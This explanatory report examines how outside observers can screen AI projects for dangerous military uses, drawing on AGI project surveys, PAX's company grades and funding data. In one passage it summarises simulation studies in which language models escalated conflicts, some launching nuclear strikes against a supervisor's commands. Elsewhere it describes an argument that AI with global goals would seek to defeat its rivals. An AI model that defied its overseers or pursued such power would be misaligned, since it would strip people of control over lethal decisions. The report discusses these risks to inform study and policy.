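# How to Identify AI Research Projects That Warrant Scrutiny for Dangerous Military Uses

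## What does it mean to screen AI projects for dangerous military uses?

Screening AI projects for dangerous military uses means using easily observed signs to pick out the few that deserve a close look. A project here is an organised effort, with its own people and money, to build or advance an AI system, whether in a company, a university or a government. Thousands of groups fit that description, and very few of them could produce a dangerous military system. Outside observers have neither the time nor the permission to study them all. They can narrow the field by asking how much money a project has and who provides it (the funding criterion), what working links it has to armed forces (military access), and whether it has a workable technical approach and the people and means to carry it out (conceptual capability).

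Screening is difficult because much AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software that detects vehicles in aerial photographs can count cars outside a supermarket or find tanks in a forest, and the code for both may be nearly the same.

### Who screens, and why

Campaign groups look for companies and laboratories to name in public and for cases to put before diplomats. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Halfway through an arms conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A research funder only has to decide whether a grant application needs extra review before any money goes out. Regulators have to decide which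 exports and foreign investments need their approval.

Intelligence agencies screen more broadly, looking for foreign projects that could shift the military balance and choosing which domestic laboratories to guard. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that US agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. The laboratories have begun to recruit from US intelligence, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

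Some strategists would have states go well beyond monitoring AI projects. Under a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) treat this as a prominent example of arms control for military AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A government that acted on the idea would need to be very sure it had identified the right project.

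Treaty inspectors are not on this list because they have no treaty to enforce. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under a UN agreement called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The United States and Russia blocked the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

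### What counts as a dangerous military system

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that national military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition covers systems whatever their purpose, including a program that schedules dental appointments at a naval base, so a screener also needs some idea of what makes a system dangerous.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that autonomous weapons, which get most of the public attention, may be the safest part of military AI because they occupy the lowest of several layers. A fault in a higher layer can do more harm than one drone firing on the wrong car, because it can misdirect an entire force. They expect an advanced military AI to combine five functions, and they argue that each could fail on a global scale even if the system never improves itself.

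One military function AI could perform is strategic planning. A program can beat every human at Go and still make a poor army commander, and the failure Turchin and Denkenberger describe is advice to strike first now or lose forever. Another function is direct control of all the units in a country's defences, including drones, ships, nuclear weapons and people, where a single wrong command could spread through the whole force. In nuclear deterrence, which covers both early warning and the "dead hand" systems that retaliate after a devastating attack, the failure is a false alarm. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms before, and Turchin and Denkenberger think a mistake would be harder to recognise if the warning came from AI.

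A system for designing and manufacturing new weapons could produce weapons that go well beyond the original plans, as the nuclear programme of the 1940s did when it led to thermonuclear bombs and the idea of the cobalt bomb. The remaining function is cyberweapons. Their use may count as an act of war, and a cyberattack that rewrote the goals of an enemy's military AI could leave it pursuing goals that neither side wanted.

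Some items on this list are already in procurement. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. They also describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces. Nuclear command and communications is one of the plan's five lines of effort.

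The worry about strategic advice also has some experimental support. In a 2024 study that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play military or foreign-policy leaders of rival nations in a simulated world that responded to their moves. All five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves still outnumbered escalatory ones, but most of the models produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, and a simulation cannot show how often a fielded system would do the same, but the results suggest that the failure is not purely hypothetical.

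A general system that gives one side a decisive advantage is the hardest case to classify. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Its makers need not intend it as a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, even benevolent ones, will acquire a subgoal of defeating its rivals and will therefore become military. That argument depends heavily on the assumption that somebody builds a system with such unbounded goals. Their simpler argument, which does not need this assumption, is that governments may seize civilian research if the military advantage of AI becomes clear, as they say happened at the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A screener who watched only weapons laboratories would miss such a project until the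 seizure.

### Why a military purpose proves little

Defenders of military AI do not accept that an AI weapon is dangerous merely because it is a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2017 essay by Bogosian, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, which argues that such weapons will be more precise than human-controlled ones and therefore less dangerous. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) accepts that military AI can bring large security benefits and asks that it be safe, lawful and of net benefit. He fears harm from buggy, poorly tested or unethically designed AI controlling critical systems such as lethal weapons.

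Turchin and Denkenberger partly answer the precision argument. They write that more accurate weapons do lower civilian casualties, but that fighters respond by hiding in densely populated areas, which offsets the gain. The argument also applies only to weapons that somebody aims, not to a false alarm in an early-warning network or a planning system that recommends a first strike.

A screener also has to consider whom the system endangers. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) tells the Department of Defense to keep comparing how far the security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, and to adapt American adoption accordingly. The US government thus treats military adoption as a goal at home and a concern abroad, and China's government presumably does the same. Whichever country's military would use the system, a screener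 has to ask what it would control and how far the harm would spread if it failed or if someone used it exactly as its makers intended.

### Capability, intent and the three criteria

Intelligence analysts have an older rule for deciding what deserves worry. In a 1958 paper on the arms race, the political scientist J. David Singer wrote it as an equation:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

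Because capability and intent are multiplied, the threat is zero if either is zero. According to Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment*, Singer was discussing Cold War disarmament and wanted states to transfer their weapons to UN custody, which would have reduced capability. In the end, the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent instead.

The rule predates Singer, who gave it a memorable form. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, traces the pairing of capabilities and intentions through declassified files from before 1958, including a US intelligence estimate of November 1950 titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. He finds that agencies were still using it half a century later, and adds that analysts have used it to organise their thinking without multiplying numbers.

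The three criteria for AI projects are stand-ins for capability and intent, since an outsider can observe neither directly. Funding and conceptual capability both stand for capability. Money buys researchers, data and computing power, and conceptual capability means that those researchers have an approach that could work. Military access stands mainly for opportunity, a term that analysts often add to Singer's two. A targeting program can do little until someone connects it to sensors and weapons, and a project with access has a way to make that connection. Access is also weak evidence of intent, because a group that seeks out a defence contract is willing to do some sort of defence work. It is only weak evidence because armies also buy payroll software, and a group with hostile aims may have no contract.

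Vandepeer compares Singer's rule with the police formula of means, motive and opportunity, but detectives mostly use that formula after a crime, to find out which suspect did it. Someone who screens AI projects must instead judge what might happen.

He objects to the rule mainly because it developed around states, whose armies analysts could count, and is too simple for smaller, looser groups. One of his examples is the London bombings of July 2005, in which four men with home-made bombs carried out the city's worst attack since the Second World War. AI projects fall somewhere between states and such groups, because a large data centre is about as easy to notice as an armoured division, but a good idea in a small team gives almost no outward sign.

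Singer's equation fits AI badly in one respect. Because it multiplies capability by intent, it gives a threat of zero for a civilian laboratory with no military plans. Building a capable system can take years, but its purpose can change in a week with a new owner, a new contract or a war, and the threat may then no longer be zero.

### How screening differs from verification

Screening starts with many projects, most of which have made no commitments about what they will or won't do. This distinguishes it from verification, which Mittelsteadt uses to mean checking whether a country's AI complies with a treaty. Verification therefore starts with an agreed rule and a party that has accepted it, and inspectors usually have some right of access.

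Under a method that Mittelsteadt proposes, for example, inspectors would examine only the part of an armed drone's software that releases the weapon, tracing its instructions back to see whether they could come from an AI or must come from a human. Screening comes earlier, when the task is to work out which of several thousand projects might be building such a drone.

A screener also cannot count on later inspection to settle every doubtful case. Mittelsteadt lists three obstacles even for inspectors with access: machine-written code that experts cannot decipher, algorithms that run without leaving a visible trace, and the secrecy that governments and companies maintain around their systems. Nobody has an instrument for AI comparable to those nuclear inspectors have used. Fujimoto and Benz describe a treaty on intermediate-range missiles under which inspectors distinguished a banned missile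 from a permitted one that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons each gave off.

### Two kinds of error

A smoke alarm illustrates the two ways any screen can go wrong. It gives a false positive when it goes off for burnt toast and a false negative when it stays silent during a fire. The base rate is how often the thing being screened for occurs, regardless of whether the alarm goes off. Here it is the share of evenings in a year when the kitchen is on fire. In most homes that share is close to zero, so even a good alarm goes off for toast far more often than for fire, and some households eventually take out the battery because of the false alarms.

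A false positive is a harmless project that the screen flags, a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses, and the base rate is the share of all projects that are dangerous. That share is small, so a screener should expect many false positives. How many are tolerable depends on what happens after a project is flagged. An unnecessary review delays a university group by some weeks, while sabotage of a harmless foreign laboratory could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. False negatives are harder to learn from, especially when the missed project is covert, meaning that the people involved deliberately hide its existence or purpose.

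For years the bigger problem may have been that hardly anyone was looking. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be "looking very hard for promising AI projects", presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence soon. He thought tracking the leader might only require watching the several best-resourced projects, but stopping all unauthorised work would take far wider surveillance, since small groups and individuals could also make some progress. Carrigan's *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* quotes the passage and criticises it as politically naive, above all for assuming that technology firms were not already tied to the national security apparatus.

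In July 2025 the US federal government instructed its agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". "Frontier" here means at or near the highest capability of the time. By September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were publicly accusing China-based AI companies of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

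## How have observers sorted AI projects so far, and how well did it work?

The fullest public attempt to list and sort AI projects comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Its director, Seth Baum, tried to find every active project in the world that was working towards AGI, and counted 45 in 30 countries (*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2017). *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and counted 72 in 37 countries. The institute wanted a factual basis for debates about ethics and policy, and military danger was only one of its interests. But the researchers did record military ties and used a project's size as a rough sign of its capability, which is close to what a screener would do.

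### How the researchers built the list

Baum used only published information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, he went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists of projects, then ran keyword searches. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added newer journal issues and proceedings, suggestions from readers of the first survey, and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did most of this between June and September 2020 and searched only in English.

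To get on the list, a project had to be active and aiming at AGI. It counted as active if it had made any visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update did not have to show progress, since the research might be going on in private. A project counted as aiming at AGI if its members used that label or were trying to build something that people generally regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence.

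A project that did only deep learning stayed off the list unless its members explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data, lies behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues made this rule because there was far too much deep learning work to examine project by project, and it would have swamped everything else. They also pointed out that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

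For each project on the list they recorded seven attributes: the type of institution, whether the source code was open, military connections, nationality, the stated goal for the AGI, engagement with safety, and size. Size came in five bands, measured roughly in full-time staff:

- small: about 5 or fewer
- small-medium: 5 to 15
- medium: 15 to 30
- medium-large: 30 to 50
- large: 50 or more

These bands were loose, because the coders also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and results. Where a company did other work, they tried to count only the AGI part. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that a project's capacity to build AGI is arguably more important than its size, but that published statements are a poor way to judge it. They used size as a proxy instead, and warn that it could be misleading.

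The coders deliberately defined military connections broadly. A project had one if a military organisation hosted it, if it took military money, or if it collaborated with a military in any other way. The link could be slight, and the joint work could have nothing to do with AGI. The coders looked for links through keyword searches and in the acknowledgements of recent papers, where academics thank their funders. They recorded a project as having no connection only if the project itself said that it did not work with militaries, and marked all other projects "unspecified".

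### The nine projects with military connections

Under these rules, nine of the 72 projects had military connections, two had none, and the other 61 (85 per cent) were undetermined. The two with none were AERA, an Icelandic project whose leader had criticised military AI in his institute's ethics policy, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding confined it to civilian purposes.

| Project | Host | Military tie on record | Size |
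|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | Past US Navy research funding; five US military institutions among its listed collaborators | Medium |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | US Navy and Army research funding | Small-medium |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | US Navy and Army research funding | Small-medium |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | An earlier project that the US Navy funded and used to distribute jobs | Medium |
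| Sigma | University of Southern California | US Army, Navy and Air Force research funding | Small-medium |
| Soar | University of Michigan and its spin-off SoarTech | SoarTech's customers include US military research laboratories and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Medium |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a Texas company | A $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military | Medium |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Small |
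| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A paper written jointly with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Medium |

The six university projects are all cognitive architectures, computer models of how memory, attention and reasoning fit together in a whole mind. Most of the ties in the table are support for this kind of basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues identify Cyc and SoarTech as the main exceptions because both did applied military work. They judged that work to be largely tactical and more likely to improve existing forces slightly than to transform them. They concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Their paper did not address whether secret programmes existed.

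Fitzgerald and colleagues count ten projects with military connections in 2017 but name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The missing one is almost certainly Cyc, because they list it as connected in 2020 and do not mention it among the projects that gained a connection in between. If so, DSO-CA, Icarus and SNePS dropped out because they had become inactive, and the two Chinese projects were added. The decrease they report from 2017 to 2020 is only one project, and it happened because a few researchers retired or changed jobs.

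One of those job changes was at DSO-CA, a cognitive architecture project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. It was probably the closest of the ten to a military. The project went quiet when its leader, Gee Wah Ng, left. By 2020 he was working for a science agency under Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs and was still publishing on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no information that the new agency was developing AGI, so they did not list it. A screener who tracked researchers as well as project names would have continued to follow his work.

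### How much the searches missed

Because the second search was wider than the first, it also gives an estimate of what the first one missed. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017, of which Baum had found about 64 per cent. He seems to have missed only small projects and one medium-sized one. That is reassuring for a screener who cares mainly about well-staffed projects, but much less so for one who worries about small teams with good ideas. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, 25 came from Crunchbase and GitHub.

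No search in 2017 could have found six of the projects active that year: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed that, according to the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, each project launched its website after 2017. But the websites, or other information about the projects, gave earlier starting dates. Mind Simulation, a Russian laboratory, dated its founding to 2014 and launched its site in 2020. The researchers inferred that about six projects active in 2020 were probably not yet visible either.

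The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that projects were staying out of sight at the same rate in 2020 as in 2017. The count also includes only projects that later went public and then turned up in an English-language search, so it misses any that surfaced in 2022 or never surfaced at all. All six projects were small or small-medium. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest ordinary explanations, such as a start-up keeping quiet while it develops its product or being slow to set up a public profile, so the figure is better evidence of how start-ups behave than of covert military work.

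One of the six, Cognitive Science & Solutions, might still have interested someone screening for military uses. Both founders had served in the military, the company ran for about three years before it had a public website, and in 2020 the founders published an article on the possible use of AGI as military technology. None of this is evidence of a weapons project, and many veterans start companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded these facts and left the company's military connections undetermined, which was correct under their rule. But because their coding scheme has only three possible answers, the company gets the same code as a hobbyist about whom nothing is known.

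### The 2020 list with hindsight

Outsiders cannot be certain which of the projects have since contributed to a dangerous military system. A more practical test is which of them went on to build the most capable general systems, since a government seeking a decisive advantage would want those most. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 2020 list included OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, but Anthropic was not founded until 2021. None of the nine projects with military connections has produced anything comparable.

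Size was a fairly good sign of which projects would later lead the field. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated only four projects as large, and two of them were OpenAI and DeepMind. The other two were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, related brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne. Military connections were a worse sign, since none of the nine projects that had them became a leader. None of the nine was even medium-large, so a screener who required both large size and a military connection would have found no projects. One who accepted either would have had 13 to examine, including OpenAI and DeepMind.

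This test is somewhat unfair to the nine, since a system can be dangerous in military hands without being general, and SoarTech and Cycorp were already selling to the armed forces. Still, the military criterion pointed away from the leading projects partly because the coders looked for ties belonging to the project and mostly disregarded those of its parent company. They noted that Google had extensive US defence contracts, but left DeepMind's ties undetermined because the contracts appeared to be unrelated to it. They also left the ties of Uber's AI laboratory undetermined, although Uber had worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on flying taxis. Yet they flagged the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence because of a single paper written with military medical researchers. A parent company can usually reassign its researchers or sell their work to a new customer, so its contracts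 are probably more informative to a screener than one shared paper.

Military connections were also easier to find for academic projects, because university researchers routinely name their funders in print and companies seldom have a reason to. Six of the 15 academic projects on the list had a recorded military connection, compared with two of the 45 corporate ones (Soar counts in both groups). Some of that difference may be real, since Fitzgerald and colleagues say US universities often have military connections, but some of it must come from where the coders were able to look.

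The deep learning rule excluded much of the work that turned out to matter. The list omitted Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, because it was not focused enough on AGI. Some of Google Brain's researchers had helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter carefully and found no AGI projects at any of them. Yet the list includes NDEYSS, a one-person GitHub project intended to create a race of digital beings.

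Self-description thus strongly influenced which projects were included. Fitzgerald and colleagues, aware of the problem, set aside another 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and they suspected that some were using the term to attract attention. They also warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look "substantially different" from the one they had described, as it now does.

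Restricting the search to AGI removed some obvious candidates for military screening. One was C-BRIC, a five-year, $27 million research programme at ten US universities, partly funded by DARPA, which was developing brain-inspired computing for autonomous systems such as self-flying drones. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered it but left it out because it was not explicitly about AGI. That was right for their purpose, but anyone screening for autonomous weapons would have wanted to include it.

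The projects' stated goals were no help in sorting them, since none of the 72 listed military advantage as a goal. Of the nine with military connections, eight had the stated goal of advancing knowledge, and the ninth, Cyc, had that of benefiting people. Fitzgerald and colleagues take this as a sign that the researchers and their host institutions, not the militaries, were setting the direction. That may well be true of basic research grants. But they also accept that anyone with ambitious military aims would be unlikely to publish them, so a screener should expect almost every project to state a harmless goal.

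### PAX's survey of technology companies

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, started from the weapons side of the problem. For its 2019 report *Don't be evil?*, it selected 50 companies in 12 countries that worked on technologies such as drones, ground robots, pattern recognition, AI software and computer hardware, then asked them about their activities and policies. PAX turned to universities in *Conflicted intelligence* (2020), part of the same series, after earlier reports on states, technology companies and arms producers.

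PAX graded each company on three questions, which it sets out in *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*:

1. Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself not to contribute to the development of such weapons?

These correspond roughly to capability, military access and intent. None of them concerns funding.

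Seven companies received the grade "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern". To earn the best grade, a company had to commit clearly to keeping its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons. The worst grade went to companies with relevant technology and military projects but no such commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Report*, the middle grade covered two quite different groups. Some did military work but had replied that they were not working on autonomous weapons. Others had no known military work and had not replied.

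PAX's approach had clear advantages over the AGI surveys. It assessed whole companies, so it took a parent company's contracts into account, and it did not depend on anyone describing their work as AGI. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent appear in both exercises. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not determine the military connections of any of these companies' AGI projects. PAX rated Microsoft "high concern", citing its bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract and its HoloLens headsets. It rated Google "best practice" and the other three "medium concern". Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI, all now established defence contractors, were also rated "high concern". However, OpenAI was not among the 50 companies. PAX had chosen firms that seemed relevant to weapons as people then imagined them, and a laboratory working on general-purpose AI did not obviously fit.

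The survey's weakness was that it relied on what companies said about themselves. General Robotics, an Israeli firm, makes Dogo, which the Future of Life Institute describes as reputedly the first combat robot designed from the start to carry a weapon. The company was graded "best practice" after its chief executive wrote that its position was not to allow lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision and a final human decision. IBM, which had a long history of building supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, was graded "medium concern" after confirming that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons. Amazon, whose main military project in the survey was a bid for the same cloud contract as Microsoft's, was graded "high concern" after it did not clarify its position despite numerous requests.

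This makes sense for a campaign, because PAX wanted companies to adopt public policies and a bad grade for silence gives them a reason to do so. It is less convincing as a way of finding dangerous projects, because a company could improve its grade by sending a letter, without changing what it was building. The company could lie in that letter, or it could truthfully answer a narrow question, as IBM did. The question about autonomous weapons left out most of the other military functions that can go badly wrong, including nuclear deterrence and strategic planning.

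The grades may also partly reflect differences in what governments publish. Of the 20 American companies in the survey, 13 were rated "high concern". Only two of the nine Chinese companies were, SenseTime and Yitu, both for police projects. The Future of Life Institute's table of the results lists no military project for any of the nine. Perhaps none had one, but it seems at least as likely that Chinese military contracts were harder for a Dutch organisation to find than American ones. A screener who treats a missing entry as evidence of no military work will tend to be hardest on the countries that disclose the most.

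Companies can also drop their commitments. Google's "best practice" grade rested on its 2018 principles, which ruled out AI for weapons, and on a formal review process that had already handled more than 100 cases. In 2025 the company removed the weapons pledge from those principles. PAX has since returned to the subject with a campaign group in Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*. They report that the technology and arms sectors are merging into a new military-industrial complex, and that companies have "abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". If that is right, the answers about commitments that PAX collected in 2019 are now of little use for screening, but its questions about technology and military projects are still worth asking.

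## How much does a project's funding reveal?

The amount of money behind a project is evidence of what it could build, and the identity of the funder is weaker evidence of what somebody wants built. These signs often conflict. The companies that spend the most on AI get most of their money from investors and ordinary customers, while many of the researchers who depend on military grants work in small university groups.

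### What a leading model costs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a running record of AI development costs by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Some of this pays for serving customers, but research alone is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of its models and most of the rest to experiments and other preparatory work. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also used less than half of their research computing for final runs.

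The most expensive final training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the record for the most expensive run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Such figures are uncertain because developers rarely publish their costs and outsiders estimate them in different ways. One method spreads the price of the chips over their useful life and adds electricity. Another multiplies the hours of computing by a cloud company's hourly price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared the two methods and got estimates about twice as high from cloud prices. The higher estimates are probably too high, because large developers own their chips or rent them at private rates.

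Data centres cost far more than any one model. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

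Given these sums, a screener can set a cost floor and ignore projects that fall below it. If the worry is that somebody will train a new general model as good as the best, a floor of $100 million excludes nearly every university group and start-up in the world, including almost everything on the 2020 list of AGI projects. Epoch AI counted five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The floor works because the cost is hard to avoid. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model, and research staff another 29 to 49 per cent. A group without the money would need to use somebody else's chips or model.

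Any floor the screener sets will go out of date, though. In February 2025 xAI released the first model that Epoch AI believes took more than 10^26 calculations to train. On current trends there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Followers may also need fewer experiments than the leaders did, since they can learn from published results, and Epoch AI thinks they could replicate those results for a fraction of the original cost. The evidence for this is limited. MiniMax put a higher share of its research computing into final training runs than OpenAI did, as we would expect if followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai did not.

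A screener therefore has to decide whether to look for the most capable system in the world or for any system above a fixed level of danger. A funding threshold that rises with the leaders' spending will miss a developer that builds the equivalent of this year's frontier model in 2028, but a threshold low enough to include that developer will also include many companies that make customer-service software.

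### Dangerous systems that cost little

Many dangerous systems do not need a frontier model. Software that guides a small drone through its last few hundred metres has to recognise a vehicle or a person and keep it centred in the picture. Engineers can start from an existing vision model and pay only for adapting and testing it.

Chinese procurement notices give some idea of prices at this end of the market. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with stated values totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Together, these contracts cost roughly as much as one or two leading training runs, and a typical one would be hundreds of times too small to meet a $100 million floor. The average is a poor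 guide to the price of any one item, because the purchases included products as different as language models, autonomous vehicles and virtual-reality equipment.

The PLA also asked for things that could do harm. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The requests included tools to support targeting, software for generating deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues also found signs that the PLA was drawing on Chinese language models trained on American chips. In such cases, someone else has already paid for the expensive training, so its cost doesn't appear in the military project's budget.

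Contract prices probably understate the full cost. McFaul and colleagues point out that firms have a reason to bid low, because winning a small public contract may give them access to invitation-only work with better margins. A few months' work may also produce only a prototype. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in their collection.

Cheap software can also depend on expensive hardware that someone else has bought. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) requested $7.7 billion for satellites that track aircraft. A program that interprets their signals might cost a tiny fraction of that, yet a fault in it could cause false alarms across the whole network.

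The table gives estimates of the minimum funding that each type of system plausibly needs. Those marked "guess" are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

| System | Least money plausibly needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition software for a small drone, adapted from an existing vision model | $50,000 to $500,000 | Guess, from the size of Chinese military AI contracts in general |
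| Planning or intelligence tool adapted from an existing language model | $100,000 to $1 million | Guess, on the same basis |
| Control software for a large drone swarm, tested on real aircraft | $5 million to $50 million | Guess, with no published price behind it |
| General model that matches the leaders a year or two late | Tens of millions of dollars | Guess, from the view of Epoch AI that followers pay a fraction of the original cost |
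| Leading general model, final training run only | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Estimate that Poleg charts |
| Leading general model, with a year of the research behind it | About $5 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's research computing in 2024 |
| One-gigawatt AI data centre | $38 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |

No single floor can serve for a range this wide. One low enough to catch the drone software would exclude almost nobody.

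### Military grants and the dispute over basic research

Armed forces fund a great deal of university research, and people disagree about what those grants show, so military funding may not settle whether a project with a small budget warrants scrutiny.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that US Department of Defense grants tie researchers to war more closely than many of them admit. They collected 9,292 of the department's calls for proposals from the government's public grants database and kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023.

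They used software to decide which documents to read closely. They searched an index for keywords and used a clustering program to group calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, which identified programmes that the department reissued regularly. They also built a 40-topic model, a statistical tool that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. Then they read documents from three long-running basic research programmes across the years, along with DARPA calls that mention AI.

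The US Department of Defense defines basic research as study "without specific applications" or products in mind. It quotes this definition in the 2024 call for its Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, then asks for work related to long-term national security needs. Another call, for research on remote sensing with lasers, suggests that the results could help aim field artillery. A third offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and a route to applied funding for researchers who wanted to continue. Widder and colleagues conclude that the "basic research" label lets academics think of their work as unconnected to killing, while they learn through the application process to frame problems as the military does.

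They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". A call praises a method's success, then points to an obstacle that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and that obstacle justifies another round of grants. A 2021 call, for instance, praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on practical problems. Military interest also followed academic fashion. Calls from 2017 and 2018 criticized deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several ruled it out, but by 2024 AI had spread into the fellowship's topics in mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

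The study has limits as a guide for screening. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative and do not count how many funding calls mention a battlefield use. A call also records what an agency hopes to get, which may differ from the work it funds. For example, a physicist may win a grant by including a paragraph about artillery in the proposal, then spend the money on laser research.

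A counterargument is that defence agencies fund much research with no weapon in mind. The US Department of Defense's basic research office quotes Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American science in the Second World War, on how basic research builds knowledge that later finds practical uses. On this view, nobody can predict those uses, and many will be civilian. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, requires by default that its researchers be free to publish their findings, a condition that a secret weapons programme could not accept. Widder and colleagues reply that the university allows exceptions and permits restricted work in semi-autonomous units. The university has also counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because it did not itself put a weapon on the vehicle.

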